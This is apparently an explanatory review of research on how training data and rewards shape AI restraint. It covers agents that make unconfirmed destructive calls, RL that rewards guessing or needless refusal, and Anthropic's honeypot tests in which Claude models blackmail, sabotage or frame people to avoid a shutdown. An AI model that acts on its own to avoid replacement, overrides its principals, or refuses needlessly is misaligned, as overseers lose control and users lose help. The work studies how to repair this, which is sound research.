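In the near-miss declines, the available tools were on the right topic but couldn't do the job. The researchers made these examples by replacing the tools in public requests with one to three others on similar subjects. They ran the original model on 6,000 of them and kept cases where it declined, using its own response as the correct answer. Training on 1,500 of these declines in place of other public examples raised irrelevance detection to 89.6%, about the same as in the original model. Unlike hard negative mining, this method used cases that the original model already handled well, so it could preserve that model's judgement but was unlikely to improve on it.

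The agent trained on these examples bought and refunded things without asking. It made 64 destructive calls without confirmation, compared with 24 for the model trained without the near misses and 7 for the original model. Success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%, and on purchases from 32% to 7%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the new examples taught the model a sharp choice between declining when a tool doesn't fit and calling it when it does, which displaced the step of asking for confirmation. The purchasing tool fits when a user wants to buy something, so the model would call it without asking.

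The researchers trained each of these versions only once, so the exact counts could change with another training run. But all five fine-tuned versions made more unconfirmed calls than the original. In three other small models, fine-tuning on the filtered data raised the number of unconfirmed calls from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. That comparison is weaker, because before fine-tuning these models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks and may rarely have reached the point of paying.

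The habit of confirming seems to have become tied to the names of the office tools, much as Lin and colleagues would expect. To weaken that link, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the effect labels into the tool descriptions and renamed the office tools in a third of the office trajectories. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, and the drop in violations per task was not statistically significant. They think that renaming the tools in every trajectory, or training on a further domain, might help more.

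Asking a question was harder still. In some office tasks, two contacts had the same first name and the agent had to ask which one the user meant. No version of the model ever did, including the original. The version trained on unfiltered data invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 such meeting requests. Yet its training had included tasks where the agent might need to ask for a meeting time, and the version trained on filtered data improved on leaderboard conversations that left out a required input. Learning to notice a missing input apparently didn't teach the model to notice that a name could refer to two people.

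### Examples of correct behaviour and examples of mistakes

Developers can also show a model what not to do. Kovalenko and Redchych made 7,580 pairs, each consisting of a good and a bad next step for the same conversation. The bad steps included sending an email without confirmation, creating a meeting twice and guessing a missing detail. Text that only warns against a behaviour lacks the better action that each pair provides.

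They continued training the model from the filtered data in four ways. The control received only more examples of correct behaviour. Unlikelihood training also lowered the probability of the bad steps, and negative preference optimisation did this with a limit on how far the probability could fall. The fourth version used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same pairs.

| Further training | Harder office tasks completed | Shop tasks completed | Irrelevance detection | Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop |
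|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct examples only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 77.5% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 66.2% | 16 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 77.4% | 71.3% | 58.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 69.2% | 5 |

DPO produced the most careful agent, with 5 unconfirmed calls, but its completion rate on shop tasks was 16.6 percentage points lower than the control's. It also completed fewer shop tasks than the original model, which had made only 7 unconfirmed calls. Much of the gain in care therefore only restored what the earlier fine-tuning had removed. The DPO result comes from a single run, and these counts can vary a lot between runs. With negative preference optimisation, unconfirmed calls rose from 16 to 53 in a second run.

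The two methods that suppressed bad steps also damaged similar good ones. One group of pairs discouraged handling items one by one when a single call could cover them all. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%. The largest group contrasted a correct call with a stock refusal, which mostly taught the model to call. When the researchers used that group alone, irrelevance detection fell to 36.2%.

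These results seem to conflict with those of Ross and colleagues, whose preference pairs improved irrelevance detection. The content of the pairs may explain the difference. In *When2Call*, asking or declining was often the preferred response to requests that closely resembled ones the tool could handle. Kovalenko and Redchych had no pairs in which declining was preferred to calling a tool that only looked suitable. They recommend writing correct examples for every decision an agent must make, including when to decline, ask and confirm.

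### Evidence from larger models

All the models that Kovalenko and Redchych trained have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may keep more of their caution during fine-tuning. But larger models also make related mistakes. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that models often misjudge when a tool will help, and that GPT-5.5 does so on the Berkeley leaderboard too. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite a 2026 study by Jiapeng Li, in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the same request arrived twice. Those figures don't show whether training data causes the mistake.

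## Rewards that count only finished tasks

Most of the agents described so far learned by imitation, so they could pick up only the kinds of restraint in their data. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, and some of these can include a good decision to stop even if nobody wrote an example of one. The agent that tidies file storage might ask before deleting a folder in one attempt out of five. But if only freeing the space earns a reward, training makes the agent ask less often. This is the fourth form of neglect, in which refrain cases are present but unrewarded.

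### When answering pays

The effect of a reward is easiest to calculate for questions and answers, where restraint means abstention. A common scheme gives the model 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the developer chooses. If *q* is the model's chance of being right, then:

average reward for answering = *q* − λ × (1 − *q*)

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays when this average is above 0. Rearranging gives the abstention threshold:

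answer if *q* > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right:

| Penalty (λ) | Threshold for answering | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |

With no penalty, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. The same rule applies to actions. The earlier requirement of 10 to 1 odds before deleting a folder corresponds to a λ of 10, or a threshold of about 91%. A reward that counts only finished tasks sets λ to 0, so it favours deletion however small the chance that it is right.

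A fixed penalty sets only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to retrain the model or switch to another. With λ at 1, the threshold is 50% for every question, however hard it is. *TIAR* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining between 1, on questions where all the model's attempts fail, and −1, on questions where they all succeed.

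### Why graded tests reward guessing

Most tests that developers use to compare models don't penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns nothing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three of the 30 right and scores 73, but also gives 27 false answers.

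*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. One is SWE-bench, where models fix software bugs. A model that reports it can't find a safe fix scores no better than one that submits a broken fix.

These tests affect models indirectly, because developers want high scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that scoreboards that measure only accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. The incentive to guess acts on models directly when developers use the same right-or-wrong grading as the reward in RL.

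Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. They show that some errors would arise even if every statement in the text were true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but most tests give developers little reason to teach this.

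Kalai and colleagues think adding a few honesty tests would not be enough, and they want the main tests to stop penalising abstention. In a talk of the same title, Vempala (2025), one of the researchers, recommended the scoring scheme described above. *Nature* published a version of the argument in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The argument about scoring holds for any wrong answer, so it doesn't depend on how "hallucination" is defined. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that not everyone agrees on a definition.

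A more serious difficulty is that models may not follow a scoring rule even when the prompt states it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several experiments that tested this. In one, models abstained about equally often whatever the stated penalty. In another, frontier models refused more as the penalty grew, but their choices still did not maximise the reward. A model trained by RL with the threshold in the prompt also remained insensitive to it. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better. Changing how a test is scored may therefore have little effect unless developers also change what they reward in training.

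### What the model never tries

Even a well-designed reward can't reinforce abstention if the model never abstains. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular RL method, has the model attempt the same task several times. It then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose the storage agent deletes the folder in all eight attempts. If every deletion earns the same reward, every attempt is exactly average, whether that reward is 1 or −10, and training has nothing to reinforce. The reward for asking could be enormous, but no attempt has earned it. (Likewise, if a training task has no honest solution, only a dishonest attempt can succeed.)

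Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out how strongly one group of attempts pushes a model towards one of two options. For the storage agent, their formula would be:

push towards asking = (*n* − 1) × *h* × (1 − *h*) × (average reward for asking − average reward for deleting)

Here *n* is the number of attempts in the group and *h* is the model's probability of asking. The push is about 250 times weaker when the agent asks 0.1% of the time than when it asks half the time. At the 0.1% rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would contain a question. If *h* is 0, the push is 0 regardless of the reward. Likewise, an agent that always asks gets no push towards deleting.

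An experiment with search agents fits this account. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After imitating 5,000 search trajectories, the model refused none of the test questions. The researchers then trained it with RL on a mix of questions, 30% of which had no answer. The model still refused only 1.8% of test questions, compared with 0.2% when every training question had an answer.

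When they skipped the imitation stage and started RL from the original chat model, the same change in the mix raised refusals from 0.5% to 52.2%, probably because the chat model still declined some questions at the start and RL could reinforce those refusals. But the model learned to decline far too often, and the share of all test questions it answered correctly fell from 47.2% to 30.5%.

### From almost never abstaining to almost always

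Bottman and Oblomkov tested how the size of the penalty affects abstention. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model school math problems and asked it to end with either a number or "I don't know". They used the same reward scheme. Before RL, the model abstained on 2% of test problems, and 70.1% of its answers to training problems were correct.

The threshold formula, run backwards, gives the critical penalty at which answering and abstaining earn the same on average:

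critical λ = 0.701 ÷ (1 − 0.701) = 2.34

They then trained the model for 100 steps with penalties on both sides of this value.

| Penalty (λ) | Accuracy at which answering pays | Test problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (both runs) |

The model kept answering with a penalty of 2.9, even though that is above the critical value, because its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, before abstention could take over (the "race" in the title). With a penalty of 9.4, accuracy needed to reach 90% but reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other. Answers disappeared from the training attempts between steps 40 and 80, which left almost none to reinforce.

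Ideally, the model would have abstained only on problems it was likely to get wrong. Instead, it mainly learned a general habit of answering or abstaining, much as chat models learn to refuse harmless requests. With the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With the two lowest penalties, it answered most of the problems on which its chance of success was below the threshold.

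A language model is prone to collapsing into always abstaining because it uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one question also changes its responses to others. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof that a learner that stores a separate choice for each situation does not collapse in this way.

Even a small penalty can cause this. Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent from the original chat model, giving it 0.05 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and it ended up refusing 99.9% of questions. They think models lean towards "lazy refusal" because declining is much easier than searching successfully. When training started after the imitation stage, the agent refused only 23.9% of questions, even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining.

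They had more success with a reward that depended on the model's estimated chance of answering each question and on how often it was currently refusing. Under one setting, the agent refused 19.2% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar swing when the easy option was a false reassurance. Their coding models had to judge whether a program was correct. A model always received a fixed reward for answering "correct", because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. It received a reward for answering "buggy" only if it also supplied an input on which the program failed. When trying to find a bug earned on average 5% less than the fixed reward, the share of buggy programs that one model called buggy fell from 66% to zero. When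 it earned three times as much, the model caught 93% of buggy programs, but the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 45%.

They recommend giving a large reward for the honest option at first, then reducing it once the model has become good at choosing that option. On a set of logic problems, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward, while models trained with that smaller reward from the start were at most 47% honest. These experiments used models with up to 3.8 billion parameters, and many settings had only one run, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger models.

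### Removing the questions that have no answer

The choice of training tasks matters as much as the size of the penalty. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix in which about 30% of the questions had no answer, for example because the question left out a number needed to solve it. The model first imitated worked examples, some of which ended in abstention, and then went through RL with GRPO. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

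| Response | Question with an answer | Question without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and correctly identifies the problem | −1 | 1 |

The researchers also trained a version without the unanswerable questions and another without the penalty for needless abstention.

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions needlessly refused | Answerable questions answered correctly |
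|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

After training without unanswerable questions, the model refused even fewer of them than the original model had. This was partly because those questions were missing and partly because the reward discouraged abstention on the questions that remained, deducting a point for "I don't know" but not for a wrong guess. A reward that scored abstentions and wrong guesses the same might have done less damage.

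This version also had the highest accuracy on answerable questions. On an ordinary test, with no unanswerable questions and no penalty for errors, it would have looked like the best of the four, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. The version without a penalty for needless abstention had the opposite fault, refusing more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

Part of the reward was for identifying the problem, which addresses the fifth form of neglect, restraint without its reasons. When Liang and colleagues removed that part, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and correctly identified the problem fell from 55.1% to 50.2%. The modest drop suggests the model had learned most of this skill by imitation.

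### When the customer's "yes" goes missing

An agent that acts without confirmation can cause harm even if it understood the request. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle orders for simulated customers of an online shop. The reward depended only on whether the shop's database ended in the right state. Training with GRPO raised the agent's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9%.

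The researchers then replaced some sentences in the customers' replies with a marker for inaudible speech. When a customer's "yes" to a proposed change was missing, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time, while the trained agent went ahead 78% of the time.

Bao and colleagues link this to the reward. If a customer really wants an exchange, the database ends up the same whether or not the agent waits for a "yes". Waiting earns no extra reward, and each extra turn adds a chance of error. But the trained agent had also practised only with customers whose replies arrived in full, so it had never needed to ask for a missing "yes". Training another agent with a penalty for unconfirmed changes would help separate the effect of the reward from that of the missing practice.

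The agent's other questions suggest that the reward affects when it asks. In a version trained with some sentences hidden, the agent asked for missing details such as order numbers and email addresses 76% of the time. It often needs these details to finish the task, so the reward gives it a reason to ask for them. The reward gives it no such reason to ask for confirmation, because it can change an order without it.

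Rewarding only completion doesn't always erode restraint. Kang and colleagues' computer-use agent first learned from examples that included refusals, and it then kept almost all of its caution through this kind of RL. The formula for the push may explain this, because an agent that refuses a task in every attempt is never rewarded for going ahead. The shop agent went ahead without a "yes" 18% of the time even before training, so its habit of asking was easier to weaken.

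Rewarding the agent for asking questions didn't solve the problem when Bao and colleagues tried it on booking tasks. In one version, they gave a small bonus for any attempt to recover missing information, and in another, only for attempts that succeeded. The bonus produced a signal different from the task reward in only 6.6% of groups in the first version and 1.9% in the second. The agent asked no more often than one trained without the bonus, and its success rate did not improve. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions at the start of the conversation.

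GRPO adds to the difficulty by giving every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it penalizes the agent for a sensible question if the conversation later fails. Bao and colleagues developed a method that compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. With it, a 2-billion-parameter model completed 76.8% of bookings when customers' replies were incomplete, compared with 72.0% under GRPO. That result measures finished bookings, so it doesn't show whether the agent confirmed more often.

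### Comparing whole attempts

A reward can also depend on how the agent reached its result. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, a language model judges four attempts at each task using their full records, including tool calls. In every pair of attempts, the one it picks as better earns 1 point, and a tie earns each half a point.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the folder task. In attempt A it asks the owner, in B it checks the folder's contents before deleting the folder, and in C and D it deletes the folder straight away. The judge might rank A first and B second, with C and D tied. The attempts would then score 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 1.5, so training would reinforce A most, B a little, and C and D not at all. A reward based only on free space would give B, C and D full marks and discourage A.

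Comparing pairs also lets the model learn even when all four attempts are acceptable or all four are bad. If the judge only labels each attempt appropriate or inappropriate, the model learns nothing from four identical labels. In a test with Qwen2.5, the model refused 79% of harmful tasks when trained with this simpler reward and 87% when trained with pairwise comparisons. That difference is within the variation between training runs, but the simpler reward left the model clearly more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools.

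The judge can still rank only what the agent tries. The method's refusal tool and safety check make the agent more likely to try refusing. When the researchers removed the separate safety check from training but kept the refusal tool, Qwen2.5 refused only 59% of harmful tasks.

The effect on harmless work varied between models. The last column comes from a separate test of ordinary tasks.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
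|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |

Three of the four models refused more harmless tasks after training. The small Qwen3 had the largest increase, although it also completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks. Qwen2.5 completed fewer tasks, but this is probably chance, since six repeat runs averaged 92%. Phi-4 also became more vulnerable to malicious instructions. After training, instructions placed in its prompt succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%, and instructions hidden in its tools' output succeeded 39% of the time, up from 28%.

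## Claude's chat-only harmlessness training and its repair

The harmlessness data Anthropic collected in 2022 consisted entirely of conversations. Most of its harmlessness data was still conversations by the time of the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, although these models could send emails and edit files on their own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces a well-known failure to this gap. In tests, Claude models blackmailed fictional people to avoid a shutdown. The gap would be an example of the third form of neglect, where a model has seen refrain cases in one setting but not in another. But the most efficient repair was a small amount of additional chat data, which casts doubt on how much the lack of tool use in the training data mattered.

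### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

The tests grew out of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of models from several developers. A fictional company gave each model a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails without approval. Each model then faced replacement by a newer version, or a change in the company's plans that conflicted with its goal. Models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks to competitors or similar acts when nothing else would protect them or their goals. They often did so despite direct orders not to.

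Kutasov and colleagues used three scenarios of this kind, which they call honeypots because each offers the model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. The model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which it takes the unethical option. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers used for their main comparison of training data, had an average misalignment rate of 22% across the three scenarios.

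In one version of the blackmail test, the model's stated goal is to serve American interests. The emails reveal that a man named Kyle is about to wipe the model with management's approval, and that he is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was ethically doubtful, then justified it by arguing that a wipe would stop them from serving the goal. Under the definition used for the storage agent, this counts as bad judgement rather than a routine action, because the model considered the alternative. A shortage of restraint examples may therefore contribute to both kinds of failure.

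### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The harmlessness training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training for coding and similar skills, had generalised badly.
3. The harmlessness training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

They think the third is largely responsible. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction, and many of its AI characters behave worse than Anthropic would like Claude to. On this account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

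Variants of the sabotage test gave some support to this idea. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Harmlessness training shapes a character called Claude, so another name may weaken the link to that training. But Sonnet 4 still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name can explain only part of the behaviour.

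The researchers then changed the pretraining expectations directly. They took a base model, which has had only pretraining, and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. They then trained the model on a general set of chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model that had skipped the stories, even though none of the stories was written to resemble the tests.

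The third explanation predicts that result, but the result doesn't rule out the others. If a faulty reward had encouraged blackmail, stories about well-behaved AIs might have counteracted that too. Also, the comparison model wasn't trained on any stories, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good AI characters from the effect of extra fiction.

Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training stages on a smaller model, which provided better evidence against the first explanation. Misalignment fell slightly and soon levelled off, but it should have risen if the harmlessness rewards had encouraged blackmail. The run provides much less evidence about the second explanation, because it focused on alignment data and could not show the effects of large-scale training for other skills.

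The model used as the starting point for another experiment also favours the pretraining account. It had received only pretraining and some general fine-tuning, with no RL of its own, and it already blackmailed in more than 60% of runs. However, the fine-tuning transcripts came from an earlier RL run and could have passed on some of that run's effects. The evidence for a gap in the harmlessness training is fairly good, but there is only weak evidence that training for other skills played no part.

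Rivera and colleagues made a similar but weaker claim about war games in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had language models make decisions in simulated conflicts and scored how far the models escalated. They conjectured that models lean towards escalation because the scholarship in their training data dwells on how conflicts escalate. Such scholarship would be one-sided in the same way, with few cases of a government rightly holding back. But the study did not vary the training text, so it could not test the conjecture. The paper also cites a 1979 work with a rival explanation. Computer-assisted war games were already producing more escalation then, possibly because the programs couldn't account for the non-material harms of war, and those programs had learned nothing from scholarship. A direct test could use the method of Kutasov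 and colleagues to train a base model on accounts of crises that leaders defused.

### Restraint with and without deliberation

For the first repair, the researchers trained the model on scenarios much like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. The researchers ran the model on these scenarios and used a language model to filter out every transcript in which it acted unethically. This left about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the model refrained.

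Fine-tuning on these transcripts only cut the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%, even though each one showed the right decision in a very similar situation. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging what was appropriate in such situations.

For the second attempt, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) while it generated the transcripts. They removed these added instructions before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be transparent and oppose deception. It also told the model to say so openly if it found a rule unjust, but to leave the final decision to people. The researchers again kept only transcripts in which the assistant refrained. This time the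 rate fell to about 3%, and then to about 1% when they increased the data to about 85 million tokens.

In the new transcripts, the assistant more often discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas in the first set it might ignore the chance to misbehave. If an assistant finishes its task without mentioning the chance for sabotage, the transcript, like a software log, contains no sign that it made a decision.

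The first set did contain some reasons. In one transcript, the assistant rejects sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity". In a second-set transcript about altering performance data, the assistant points out that this would falsify records and break a rule, then plans to finish its assigned work, document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The second set therefore has more ethical reasoning, and it also differs in what the assistant does instead of misbehaving. Kang and colleagues likewise found that their computer-use agent needed examples of working around a hazard as well as of stopping.

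The first result may also have been weak because the model had written those transcripts without help. Sonnet 4 already refrained in 78% of test runs, so many of the examples may have repeated what it would have done anyway. In the DataRx experiments, refusals improved safety more when they answered requests the model would otherwise have fulfilled. The temporary instructions had a similar advantage because they produced responses the model was less likely to write by itself.

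In one variant, the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses and kept it there during training. The instruction normally makes misbehaviour more likely, so training on a good response to it corrects the model more. They report that this lowered the misalignment rate further.

Training so close to the test also makes the test less informative. The training did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

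### Advice to people with a dilemma

In the next dataset, "difficult advice", the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In each conversation, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice without using any tools.

In one example, a security architect at a power company asks about a rule requiring human approval for any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network. The company introduced the rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now move faster than the approvals, and the architect wants to know how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to choose a number and suggests finding out what went wrong the first time. It then proposes letting minor, reversible measures run automatically and immediately, while requiring human approval for anything that could seriously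 disrupt service, and asks whether approvals could be faster. The assistant thus explains when to act and when to wait, which a bare refusal would not have done.

Just 3 million tokens of such advice achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the experimental models in an older version of the automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues made the data in six steps:

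1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message and any system prompt.
4. Have Claude improve this draft, for example by removing details that a real user would be unlikely to include.
5. Generate a response with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
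6. Give Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, barely better than no extra training.

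| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment rate in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of test-like scenarios, assistant refrains | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, more reasoning about values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | 19% |
| 3 million tokens of difficult advice | About 1% |

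### Documents about the constitution, and more stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice had taught ethical reasoning as well as right answers, so they tried to teach the constitution more broadly. They had Claude write documents that looked like ordinary pretraining text. Claude listed about 100 types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote several documents for each subtype and revised them. A final check removed those that did not fit the constitution. Some documents criticise the constitution, because the researchers wanted a range of opinion. None was supposed to show an AI model breaking it, because the trained model might learn that it behaves that way too.

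Models learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. The researchers suggest this is because models already learn facts from documents during pretraining. Chat examples full of unfamiliar facts might teach a model to make things up when asked about the topic.

Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories describe ordinary difficult conversations. They narrate the AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm, so they include reasons for its behaviour that a record of its actions would leave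 out. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this psychological content is necessary or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work as well.

The 19% rate is much higher than the 1% from difficult advice, but the two aren't directly comparable. Training on the advice improved a finished model that had misbehaved in 22% of runs across three tests. The documents went into a base model before its chat training, and their results cover only blackmail. The blackmail rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, so more documents may lower it further.

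Even after training on the documents, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same difference. A model can apparently learn what Claude would do without fully treating itself as Claude, which fits the idea that part of the problem lies in the character the model adopts.

The researchers also tested whether later RL would undo the gains. They prepared four versions of a small model, one of which received only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, and then each received either general fine-tuning, high-quality harmlessness examples or conversations about the model's own values. The versions that behaved better before RL continued to behave better during it. This RL used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that the gains would survive RL that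 rewards only task completion.

### Tools that the model never needs

Putting tools into the harmlessness training would be a more direct way to close the gap. Anthropic's basic RL tasks covered many topics, but most were a harmful request or an attempt to get around the model's safeguards, with little or no system prompt. The researchers added tool definitions to some of these tasks and made the system prompts more varied and complex. They did not change the user's requests, and the tools were never useful for them.

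When training included the altered tasks, the misalignment rate on the honeypot tests fell faster. Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement small but significant, although their introduction calls it substantial. They changed the system prompts and the tools together, so the tools may account for only part of the improvement.

The formula for the log-odds of acting suggests why an unused tool could help. Suppose a training mix includes a list of tools with half of its ordinary tasks but with none of the requests that the model should refuse. A model that matches these frequencies would treat a list of tools as overwhelming evidence for acting, because the list appears only where acting is right. If half of the requests to refuse also came with a list of tools, its presence would no longer be evidence for or against acting.

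However, if this link had been the main cause of the blackmail, breaking it should have helped more, and advice given in chats without tools should have helped less. The subject matter of the old data may have been a bigger problem than its format. In a typical harmlessness example, a user asks for something bad and the model has to refuse. In the honeypots, the model comes up with blackmail itself while pursuing a legitimate goal, so it has to reject its own plan. Difficult advice covers this conflict between a reasonable goal and an improper way of reaching it, though the goal is the user's.

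### Reasons, quality, diversity or quantity

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The drop from 15% to 3% is their clearest evidence, because both training sets used the same kind of scenario and showed the assistant refraining. Repeating some of these measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

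The temporary instructions asked for reasons, but they also favoured particular values, such as transparency and leaving final decisions to people. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers could delete them from the better transcripts, keep the actions and train another model on what remains. Learning only a habit of writing an analysis first, which is also a possibility in Si and colleagues' experiments, is unlikely to explain the results here, because models that chose blackmail had often analysed the situation too. After training on difficult advice, a model in the same scenario considered five options, including blackmail, and accepted the wipe because the company had approved it legitimately.

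The final rewriting step suggests that the quality of the reasons matters. Training on the unrevised advice lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%, even though advice normally contains explanations and the model had been told to follow the constitution when writing it. Explanations alone therefore aren't enough. "Quality" here means only agreement with the constitution, as judged by Claude. The rewrite could have changed the recommendations, the reasons behind them or just the tone, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

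Temporary instructions were enough for the test-like scenarios but not for the advice, which is a little puzzling. The scenarios resembled the tests so closely that a model could reuse their reasoning almost unchanged. Advice to a power company has much less in common with blackmail, so it may help only if it clearly conveys a general principle.

More data helped within a single type, as the fall from 3% to 1% shows. Quantity can't explain the difference between types, since the difficult advice did as well as 28 times as much test-like data. The evidence on diversity is the weakest. Difficult advice may cover a wider range of situations than the honeypots, but the researchers did not vary its range while holding everything else constant. The experiment with tools and system prompts did increase diversity, but had a small effect.

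Across the experiments, examples of restraint helped most when they included good reasons that also applied in other situations.

### How far the repair generalises

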